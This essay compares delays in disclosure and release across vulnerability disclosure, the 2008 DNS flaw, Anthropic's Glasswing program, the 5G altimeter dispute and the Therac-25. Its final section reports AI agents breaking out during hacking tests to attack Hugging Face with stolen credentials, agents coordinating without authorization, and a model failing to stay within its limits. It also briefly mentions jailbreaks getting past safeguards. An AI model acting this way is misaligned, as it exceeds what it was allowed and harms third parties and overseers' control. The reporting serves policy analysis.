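A researcher who finds a software flaw can publish it at once, which alerts both users and criminals, or tell only the seller, who may leave it unrepaired for years because nobody outside knows about it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the seller privately and sets a date for publishing the details. This gives the seller early access to the information, while everyone else waits until that date.

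In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a coordinator who acts for the public and sets the date for disclosing a flaw, and a seller who decides how quickly to release a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. The seller pays for the repair but bears only part of the users' losses, so without a disclosure date the seller takes longer than would be best for everyone.

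In an invented example, a seller can repair a flaw in 30 days for $50,000 or in 120 days for $10,000. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, since a few criminals may already know it, and $5,000 a day once it is public but unrepaired. The seller bears a tenth of these losses.

| Finder publishes | Seller's repair takes | Users' losses | Cost of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 30 days | 150 | 50 | 200 |
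| After 30 days | 30 days | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Never | 120 days | 120 | 10 | 130 |

If the finder never publishes, the slow repair costs the seller 22 (10 plus a tenth of 120) and the fast one costs it 53, so the seller chooses the slow one. If the finder will publish on day 30, users lose 5 a day for the last 90 days of a slow repair. That raises the seller's cost for the slow repair to 58, so it chooses the fast one.

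A publication date can also be too early. If the finder publishes on day 15 and the seller can't finish before day 30, the total is 140, which is worse than permanent secrecy. But Arora and colleagues show that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the usual period before disclosing a flaw. From 2021 the team also held back the details for 30 days after a patch came out, so that users had time to install it, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Willis (2025), who works at Project Zero, pointed out that a finished patch may not reach users directly, because other companies often build the repaired code into their own products and each must release its own update.

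### The DNS repair of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Early in 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to plant false answers in the servers that do this. Someone who typed a bank's address correctly could then have reached a criminal's copy of the site. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so most companies' DNS software had it. If one company had released a patch early, attackers could have studied it and attacked the other companies' customers.

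Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, a veteran of DNS software. On 31 March sixteen engineers, including people from Microsoft and Cisco, met at Microsoft's headquarters, where Kaminsky explained the flaw in full. They agreed to release their patches together on 8 July.

They also chose a repair that revealed little about the flaw. A DNS server accepted any reply that carried the right number out of 65,536 possibilities, and Kaminsky had found a way to keep guessing until one matched. The patch made the attacker guess a second number at the same time. This made many kinds of guessing attack harder, so a criminal who studied the patch couldn't easily tell which kind Kaminsky had discovered.

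Kaminsky told far less to the buyers, which were the companies and internet providers that ran DNS servers. He asked them to install the patch at once and promised to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August. He also asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then. Some experts suspected that he was advertising his talk or had rediscovered an old problem. Kaminsky privately explained the flaw to a few of them, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, who then told the public that the danger was real. Buyers who can't see the proof may still believe a known sceptic who has seen it.

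Briefing sceptics also made a leak more likely. On 21 July another researcher published a good guess at the flaw, and Matasano posted a full explanation by mistake. The firm soon removed it, but copies had spread, and working attack code appeared within days. The flaw had stayed secret for 16 weeks after the meeting at Microsoft, including only 13 days after the patch was released.

Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test whether the DNS server they used was safe. In the first days after the patch, 86 percent of the servers tested were vulnerable. Around 24 July, 52 percent still were. Secrecy had given the sellers enough time to prepare the patch, but these figures suggest that about half the buyers hadn't finished installing it when the secret came out. The people who ran the test may not have been typical, though.

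### Withholding the model

Kaminsky's group had one flaw to keep secret, whereas Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could find thousands that nobody could list in advance. Anthropic therefore withheld the model itself from everyone except about 50 organizations, including its launch partners, which received access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

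According to Anthropic, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

Mozilla's result is the clearest success because it counts repairs as well as discoveries. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws, although Mozilla had also gained practice and may have searched for longer.

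Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November it had found 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087 of them, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Maintainers had patched 629 of those reported, or about one in eight.

Progress depended on how quickly people could check and patch the flaws. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Anthropic said these companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company with engineers and a generally available model may therefore fix more flaws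 than a volunteer who receives reports from a restricted model.

Critics think even these figures overstate the program's success. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's dashboard with the ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual findings. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger in November, about a third of the dashboard's number, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the difference may come from slow record-keeping, since Anthropic updated the ledger only occasionally and in bulk, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

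Garrity also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 percent high or critical. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, had a worse experience. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34. Nineteen weren't security flaws, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity.

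Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic expects people to trust results it won't publish in detail. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the delay is achieving much.

Early access seems to have achieved less than you would expect from the number of flaws found, at least for open-source software. A longer delay would have helped the software's maintainers, but paying more people to check and repair flaws would probably have helped them more.

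### Why secrets last less long

While maintainers work through their backlog, other people find the same flaws. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), this has happened several times to the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, with flaws that AI tools had found first. Details of flaws also leak before the agreed date. This happened in October 2026 with a flaw in the programming language PHP, and PHP's developers had to rush out a fix. In November Calif, the research firm also involved in the PHP case, published a flaw in Java early because it had leaked too. Hackaday reports that Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon.

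Google and Anthropic have responded by giving sellers less time. Google's Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the seller has released no patch or released one the day before. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious ones after 30 days and the rest after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

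In the invented example, this would mean that users now lose more than 1 a day while a flaw is secret. Project Zero argues that attackers with AI models are more likely to find the flaw themselves and can turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports similar reasons from Anthropic.

A shorter period helps only if sellers can meet it. The companies to which Project Zero reports most flaws warned, when consulted, that a harsh deadline could make them fix its discoveries before more dangerous ones. Some sellers that couldn't keep up might stop trying. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out eventually. Anthropic's policy allows a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress, whereas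 Project Zero has abolished its grace period. Anthropic's policy seems better suited to volunteers, provided they answer the report.

### A head start for defenders

If attackers with a capable model can rediscover flaws quickly, keeping the model from them may protect users better than keeping each flaw secret. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker, with 48 weekly rounds.

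1. The laboratory chooses a window, the number of weeks in which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can also keep the new model from both sides, which the paper calls an embargo.
2. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a working means of attack. Each side attempts one step a week, and the chance of success depends on its model.
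3. After the patch comes out, about a ninth of users install it each week, so everyone is protected after nine weeks. The attacker can also study the patch and build an exploit from it.
4. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week. Each attack does 1 unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more people do.
5. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best play for every possible window. The laboratory then picks the window with the best result for the defender after subtracting its own cost of delay.

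The attacker has an advantage because it has fewer steps to complete. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the paper estimates *p* at 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit, so the attacker needs about 7 weeks. The defender needs about 10 weeks, because it has to find the flaw, write a patch (*p* = 0.31), test it (*p* = 0.37) and spend a week releasing it. The other rows below show the same calculation for two older models. The calculation leaves out exploits built from patches.

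| Model that both sides have | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to a released patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both sides, but by these estimates they have turned a small lead for the defender into a lead for the attacker. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender needs 10 weeks and the attacker 12, so on average the patch comes out first. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the models are.

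The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly change (13.79 to 13.22). When the defender gets Mythos Preview but the attacker stays with Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fall to 9.47.

With two flaws to repair, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It saves the defender 3.48 compared with a public release and costs the laboratory 1.2, at an assumed rate of 0.05 a week. An embargo does worse because the defender also has to work with the older model.

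The length of the window is the least reliable result. The window is 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two, and the game can handle at most three flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard lists tens of thousands of candidates. The game's penalty for delay is an assumption. GPT-5.1 estimated the success probabilities from published test results while playing five imaginary security experts, who may well share the same mistakes because they are all one model. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates within the range of the personas' disagreement, and early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of trials. That supports giving defenders some head start, but the result follows mostly from the game's assumption that the attacker has a shorter route.

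The game also has only one laboratory, so no competitor can shorten the gap by releasing a similar model. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI put GPT-5.6, which reportedly had similar abilities, on general sale in July, 13 weeks after Glasswing began. GPT-5.6 had safeguards, so attackers didn't immediately get all those abilities, but a laboratory can't count on a gap of 24 weeks.

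The game also leaves out leaks, although every organization that joins an early-access program adds people who could misuse the model or lose their passwords. It assumes that defenders can keep the model, but *Policy Pulse* (2026) pointed out that those given Mythos 5 lost it three days later.

### The buyers left outside

The game's single defender represents everyone who has something to repair, but a real program has to leave most of them out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join, many from fields such as power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. About 200 partners had been admitted, while Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need tools like these.

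Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect is a sensible way to reduce external harm. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, it also protects users who have no connection to Glasswing. But the rule favours large organizations, and not everybody outside benefits from their repairs. Patches from Mozilla or Cisco won't fix software that a small bank's own staff wrote, and criminals may target that bank if big banks become harder to rob.

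Early access makes a delay easier for the partners and the seller, but it can make the delay harder for the buyers left out, who then need a larger payment to accept it. The buyer in the earlier example would have accepted a two-month delay for a payment of 14. If a competitor inside the program takes business worth 5 a month from it, the payment has to rise to 24.

Sharing what the partners learn would reduce the unfairness without giving more people access to the model. At first Anthropic required partners to keep their findings inside the program. In May it let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed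 for this because the program excluded most bank supervisors. But the new rule lets each partner decide whether to share, and a company may not want to publicize its own weaknesses.

Giving more buyers early access is the more obvious remedy, but it makes leaks more likely and can provoke the government, as Anthropic found when it expanded the list that US officials had approved.

Partners may also have a reason to prolong the wait. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a longer window never increases the damage the defender suffers, because the defender keeps the same model and the attacker keeps a worse one. Only the laboratory's losses from delay end the window. A real partner may have commercial reasons too. A security company, for example, can sell a service based on a model its competitors can't get. A seller that asks such a partner whether the public release is safe yet should treat the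 answer with some suspicion.

The benefit to outsiders doesn't grow at the same rate. A 24-week window saves 3.48, and keeping the attacker a generation behind for the whole game seems to save only 3.75. A partner that asked for another 24 weeks would keep its commercial advantage for longer but add very little safety.

Setting a date before the partners join would limit this. Project Zero publishes on schedule partly because arguing with each seller over whether a flaw was fixed had become unmanageable. An AI company can't safely promise a public release on a fixed day, since its safeguards may not be ready. But it could promise to give the model, from a fixed day, to any defender that meets its security requirements. Existing partners would then have no say in whether their competitors get access.

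## What happens when the repair takes longer than the seller will wait?

A delay with a fixed end date works well if the repair is done by then. In the American dispute over 5G phone masts near airports, the repair took about 21 months longer than the sellers had first agreed to wait. In the meantime, the sellers switched on most of their masts and accepted limits on the rest.

### Masts and altimeters

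A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves of 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz (GHz) off the ground. AT&T and Verizon planned to run their new 5G mobile service between 3.7 and 3.98 GHz, in a range called the C-band. Although the two ranges don't overlap, some altimeters also pick up strong signals from the neighbouring band, which can make them give a false height or none.

Pilots need the altimeter most when they can't see the runway, and other systems on the plane use its readings too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, warned that interference could keep the Boeing 787's engines and brakes from switching to landing mode. The plane might then fail to stop on a wet or snowy runway.

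AT&T and Verizon were the sellers, and their buyers were phone customers who already had mobile service. The danger was to airlines and their passengers, so this was a case of external harm. Unusually, the airlines also owned the equipment that needed repair. The masts worked as intended, but each vulnerable aircraft needed a filter or a new altimeter.

The sellers had spent $68 billion between them on C-band licences at a government auction, according to The National's *Verizon and AT&T agree to delay some 5G services to temper airlines' worries*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which held the auction, had concluded that the service posed no risk to planes.

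A delay would have been much cheaper before the auction. The FAA's *5G and Aviation Safety* describes warnings from the aviation industry going back to 2015. In 2020 the FAA asked in a letter to postpone the auction, but the agency that coordinates the government's use of radio frequencies never put the letter into the FCC's official file. Once the companies had paid, their money earned nothing while they waited. If it could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, a complete two-week delay cost them about $130 million.

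### The refusal in January 2022

The companies had planned to start on 5 December 2021. After the government approached them in November, they agreed to wait until 5 January and to limit their signals until July, which went beyond what the FCC had required, according to RTTNews. On New Year's Eve, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and FAA head Steve Dickson asked for up to two more weeks. They warned in a letter quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022) that without a solution there would be "widespread and unacceptable disruption" as planes diverted.

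The FAA could only ask the wireless companies to wait, because their licences came from the FCC. But under an order it had issued in December, it could forbid planes to land in poor visibility near a 5G mast. This was awkward leverage, because a ban would hurt airlines and passengers first, and would put pressure on the wireless companies only if the public blamed them for the cancelled flights.

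The companies refused on 2 January. Shepardson (2022) reported in *AT&T, Verizon CEOs reject U.S. request for 5G deployment delay* that they called the proposal "an irresponsible abdication" of control over their own networks. They offered instead to keep 5G away from airports for six months, using zones like those in France. Fierce Network reported that the zones would cut the signal at least tenfold on the runway and over the last mile of the approach.

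The two chief executives wrote, "The laws of physics are the same in the United States and France." FAA officials answered that French 5G signals were weaker and used frequencies further from those used by altimeters. Verizon replied that it would start with the same frequencies as France and enlarge its zones to account for its stronger signal. By then the two sides were arguing about the size of the zones, which is much easier to settle than whether the danger exists. The proposed zones were still smaller than the FAA wanted.

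The regulators' disagreement made it easier for the companies to refuse, because they could point out that they were already doing more than the FCC thought necessary. Next TV's *AT&T, Verizon Won't Further Delay 5G Rollout* reported that Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, called Buttigieg's request "highly irregular". Carr also argued that nearly 40 countries used the C-band without harmful interference. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2022) objected that almost all of those countries used weaker signals, exclusion zones or frequencies further from the altimeters'.

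On 3 January the companies accepted the two-week delay after all, along with limits around 50 airports. Axios' *FAA and wireless carriers reach new deal on 5G* attributes the January limits to warnings from airline chief executives about catastrophic disruption to flights. The main airline group had also said it might go to court that same Monday if the FCC did nothing. The companies had heard the technical case for months, so I suspect the prospect of stranded passengers did more to change their minds.

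### From a national delay to particular runways

The two weeks were useful. The companies told the FAA where their masts were and how strongly they would transmit, and altimeter makers tested their products against those signals. The danger to the 787 also came to light, and the FAA chose the 50 airports based on traffic, location and how often visibility was poor.

On 5 January no plane could have landed in poor visibility at any of the 88 airports most directly affected. The FAA then cleared aircraft as it received test results for their altimeters. It had cleared 45 percent of the American commercial fleet by 16 January, 62 percent by the launch on 19 January, 78 percent a day later and about 90 percent by 27 January. The clearances covered only some airports at first, and each depended on both the aircraft type and the altimeter model.

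On 28 January the FAA announced that better data had let it draw smaller, more precise zones around airports, which allowed the companies to switch on more masts. This gave the companies a good reason to keep sharing information. Under a nationwide delay, telling the FAA exactly where a mast stood would have gained them nothing until the delay ended.

The FAA quickly cleared most of the fleet, but it did so while the companies were keeping some masts near airports off and running others at reduced power. *FAA Provides Update on 5G C-Band Implementation and Altimeter Retrofit Deadline* (2023), from the American Association of Airport Executives, explains that these limits made it easier to show that altimeters were safe. The rapid clearances therefore don't prove that the FCC had been right, though they do suggest that a national delay until every aircraft had a filter would have been much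 broader than the danger required.

### The airlines run short of time

AT&T and Verizon's limits on 5G around US airports were due to end on 5 July 2022, but many aircraft still needed work. In a mid-June letter, the FAA urged airlines to hurry and warned that there were "no guarantees" that every large market would keep its safeguards, according to *AT&T and Verizon delay 5G rollout around US airports for another year* (2022). Three days later, the FAA announced that the companies would keep some limits until July 2023.

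The new agreement set a schedule for both sides. The companies could raise the power of their signals near airports each month. Airlines had to fit filters to the most vulnerable regional aircraft by the end of 2022, and the FAA expected them to finish most of the larger planes by July 2023. Mechanics could usually install a filter within a few hours, but designing, approving and manufacturing the equipment took longer.

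The airlines complained that the FAA was rushing them. Light Reading's *AT&T, Verizon agree to another year of C-band mitigation around airports* reports that the airlines' trade group, Airlines for America, had learned only that week that 4,800 aircraft would need work. The FAA hadn't approved a solution for most of the fleet, and manufacturers hadn't made the parts, so the group called July 2023 "an arbitrary deadline". The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines worldwide, denied that the affected airlines had agreed on that date, according to HSToday. The FAA replied that its schedule reflected "the realities of the marketplace".

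Both sides were partly right. When the deadline arrived, 6,102 of 7,128 American airliners (85.6 percent) and two thirds of the foreign aircraft had suitable altimeters. The airlines finished upgrading the remaining American planes by the end of September. The FAA had also limited the penalty for being late by letting planes without suitable altimeters keep flying until February 2024, though they could not make certain landings in poor visibility.

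The sellers' impatience seems to have sped up the repair. AAAE says the main reason for the new deadline was pressure from the wireless companies, though the FAA also wanted to stop issuing thousands of separate restrictions and approvals. AAAE represents airport managers, who had no obvious reason to give the wireless companies credit. If AT&T and Verizon had been willing to wait indefinitely, the airlines would have had less reason to buy filters.

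### Who paid for the filters?

The FAA didn't say in its June 2022 announcement who would pay. It later required aircraft operators to fit the equipment, and AAAE's *FAA Finalizes Deadlines for Airlines to Retrofit Airplane Altimeters* (2023) reports the expense as a cost to the aviation industry. So the airlines apparently paid to protect their planes from the wireless companies' new product, while those companies bore the cost of waiting.

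In January 2023 the FAA estimated the remaining cost at $26 million, assuming that about 1,000 aircraft needed new altimeters or filters. It later raised the estimate to $35.2 million. At the original average of $26,000 per aircraft, work on all 4,800 would have cost about $125 million. A complete two-week delay cost AT&T and Verizon roughly the same amount at the assumed 5 percent, so they could have gained by paying for the filters themselves if that had saved even a few weeks. An early offer might have persuaded manufacturers to start sooner, though it couldn't have produced an approved filter immediately. The offer would also have weakened the suspicion that airlines were exaggerating the danger to avoid paying for new equipment.

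The government is trying this approach with the next set of frequencies. In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction the range from 3.98 to 4.2 GHz, which runs up to the altimeters' band. This time the FCC and the FAA wrote their rules together. The FAA (2026) says the FCC will limit the power of the new signals, leave a buffer between the two bands and give airlines a rebate for new altimeters. Money from the auction will fund the rebate.

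According to AAAE's *Regulatory Alert* (2026), airlines must fit the new altimeters by 30 December 2030, and the wireless companies may start service in the 75 largest metropolitan areas the next day. Bidders will know this before they bid, so they can offer less to allow for the wait. The FAA says that without the rebate and the fixed schedule, commercial aircraft would have received the new equipment several years later.

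In March 2023 AT&T, Verizon and two smaller companies agreed in writing to keep some of the original limits, but only until 1 January 2028, almost three years before airlines must have the new altimeters. AAAE had urged the FAA to get the limits extended until the airlines were ready.

### The Therac-25

The wireless companies agreed to wait although nobody had been hurt. But the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), injured six patients before regulators asked hospitals to stop using it routinely. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and government files.

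The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made the X-rays by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and they passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge overdose. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits that prevented this, but AECL relied mainly on software in the Therac-25.

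Eleven hospitals and clinics had the machine, five in the United States and six in Canada. One reason to buy it was that it could give both kinds of treatment, so a hospital that switched it off could lose both. Patients were often partway through weeks of treatment, and finding them another machine can't have been easy.

In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, was badly burned, and the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam. AECL said it couldn't have. In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL couldn't reproduce the failure but blamed a faulty switch, and it claimed its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

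That claim misled the hospital in Yakima, Washington, when a patient there developed strange burns in December. AECL wrote that the machine couldn't have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later said the staff hadn't believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement in safety.

Nobody had given these buyers a proper warning. The seller knows the most about whether its product is dangerous, but it also has the most to lose by answering honestly when a buyer asks.

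The denials ended after two accidents in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 a patient who should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000. AECL's engineers found nothing and suggested an electrical fault, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat her exact steps. They found that if she corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, the machine could miss the correction and set the beam for the wrong treatment. AECL could reproduce the fault only after Hager told its engineer to type faster.

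### Repairing a machine while hospitals use it

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to disable one key on the keyboard, by removing its cap and taping over the contacts, and to carry on treating patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or its dangers and wasn't urgent enough in tone. In May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan for repairing it.

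The FDA and AECL spent the rest of the year exchanging drafts while hospitals kept using the machine. On 17 January 1987 another patient in Yakima received a massive overdose and later died of complications. The cause was a different software fault. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the machine then skipped its check of the turntable. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but nobody had installed them yet.

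Disabling one key could prevent only the failure that Hager had found. In February an FDA official wrote that he wasn't convinced there were no other faults that could cause serious injury. The FDA and its Canadian counterpart agreed to act together and both told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. AECL wrote to hospitals on 20 February, 20 months after the Marietta accident, and the advice stayed in force until August.

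The FDA made an exception for any patient whose need for treatment outweighed the risk, provided the staff took extreme care. Canada also allowed necessary treatment to continue, but it required AECL to tell hospitals how to operate the machine safely or admit that it couldn't be operated safely. These exceptions made the request easier for hospitals to accept, because they didn't have to turn away patients who might die without treatment.

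### What the users changed

Hospitals had formed a users' group in the summer of 1986 and compared their experiences. At its first meeting, all the users present complained about how little information they had received. AECL's representative replied that the company didn't want to spread rumours. Some hospitals had already added their own safety devices. AECL called one in Vancouver redundant, but the other users disagreed.

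Every hospital attended the second meeting, in March 1987, along with AECL and regulators from both countries. They reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a course of action in one day, after AECL and the FDA had spent nine months writing to each other. The hospitals also ranked the changes they wanted by importance. AECL included three of the requested hardware changes in its final plan, but it refused to show the hospitals the software's source code, and the machine still kept no printed record that could help diagnose faults.

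Work on the repair continued after the meeting. The FDA sent further questions in April, and AECL issued its final plan in July. But Leveson and Turner conclude that the users drove the process and that AECL was slow to respond. They also argue that manufacturers have more reason to satisfy customers than to satisfy government agencies. Here the customers could say which repairs they needed before they would trust the machine again.

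The repair added hardware that would cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software was doing. An FDA official admitted that his agency couldn't be certain it had found every software error, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. Hospitals therefore didn't have to wait for error-free software, which might never have been achieved.

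### How narrow can a delay be?

Narrowing the request made delay more acceptable in both disputes. In the same letter, AT&T and Verizon refused to delay their whole network but offered to limit it near airports. Hospitals could stop routine treatment and still treat their most urgent patients.

A narrow delay is safe only if people know where the danger lies. Engineers could measure the strength of a 5G signal on a runway and test each altimeter against it. Nobody could locate all the faults in the Therac-25's software this way, so disabling one key left patients exposed to the undiscovered ones.

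A jailbreak of an AI model looks more like the Therac-25 problem. A seller might offer to keep the model on sale and block only dangerous requests, but the jailbreak gets past the safeguards that would do the blocking. Limiting who can use the model, as the government did when it let selected organisations have Mythos 5 back, doesn't rely on those safeguards in the same way. An independent barrier, like the hardware added to the Therac-25, could also limit the damage when the safeguards fail.

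Agreement between regulators also seems to have mattered. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator, acting alone, asked AECL for several changes, and AECL made only some of them. When the United States and Canada acted together in February 1987, AECL sent the letters they wanted within two weeks. But by then the regulators could also cite four more accidents, so their agreement may not fully explain AECL's response.

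People acted faster in response to visible harm than to argument. The clinic in Tyler took its machine out of service the day after the first accident and immediately after the second. Neither the physicist's question from Marietta nor the Canadian regulator's demands had stopped any machines. In the 5G dispute, six years of warnings didn't delay the service. The companies first agreed to wait a month before the launch, and agreed to another delay when mass flight cancellations were days away.

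This pattern comes from two cases, and the 5G case fits it only loosely because the companies were responding to disruption rather than injury. Even in the Therac-25 case, an injury made a difference only when staff connected it with the machine. Staff at the Yakima hospital saw the first injured patient's burns, accepted AECL's explanation and kept treating people with the machine for another year.

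## Can one AI company wait while its rivals keep selling?

AT&T and Verizon compete for the same customers, but they postponed their 5G service together, so neither lost business to the other while it waited. An AI company that holds back a model on its own can lose customers to a rival the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back more than once in 2026.

### OpenAI's delays

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes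 a later OpenAI investigation that traced the attack mainly to an unreleased research model and found that agents had worked together without authorization. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents in the attack.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this stage of training, which prepares the models for release, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

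OpenAI also delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that month. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 3 September it began giving Astra to a limited set of organizations, with subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

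OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but halted the release on 28 September over concerns its own researchers had raised, KTVU reported. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to Reuters.

### Anthropic's two delays

On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced two separate delays in an essay, and many reports ran them together.

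Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend and value), and that no incident caused the delay.

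The other pause covers models that Anthropic has already built. The company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable ones, and some launches were delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation but treats the six weeks as the length of the release pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) has a headline about a release, but the article is about training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two pauses.

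The training delay and the release pause affect buyers differently. Nobody could have used the next model in November anyway, so customers lose nothing from the training delay until the day that model would have gone on sale. The release pause keeps a finished product from them now, with no set end date. Unlike the training delay, it also protects outsiders from misuse in the near term.

It is hard to say how much customers have lost, because Anthropic kept selling new models that autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter. Amodei didn't say which launches had been delayed.

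An earlier delay probably set Anthropic back more. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. Selected partners had the model from April, but ordinary customers had to wait for Fable 5.

| Delay | Reason given | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Safeguards too weak to prevent serious misuse | February to June | Fable 5 on general sale, with classifiers |
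| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Resumed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | 7 August to 3 September | Limited release, then subscribers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authority in tests | From 28 September | October release shelved |
| Anthropic's next model (pretraining) | Theft of weights, alignment | November to January at least | Unfinished on 30 November |
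| Anthropic's new frontier models (general release) | Misuse classifiers too weak | Until they improve | Some launches postponed |

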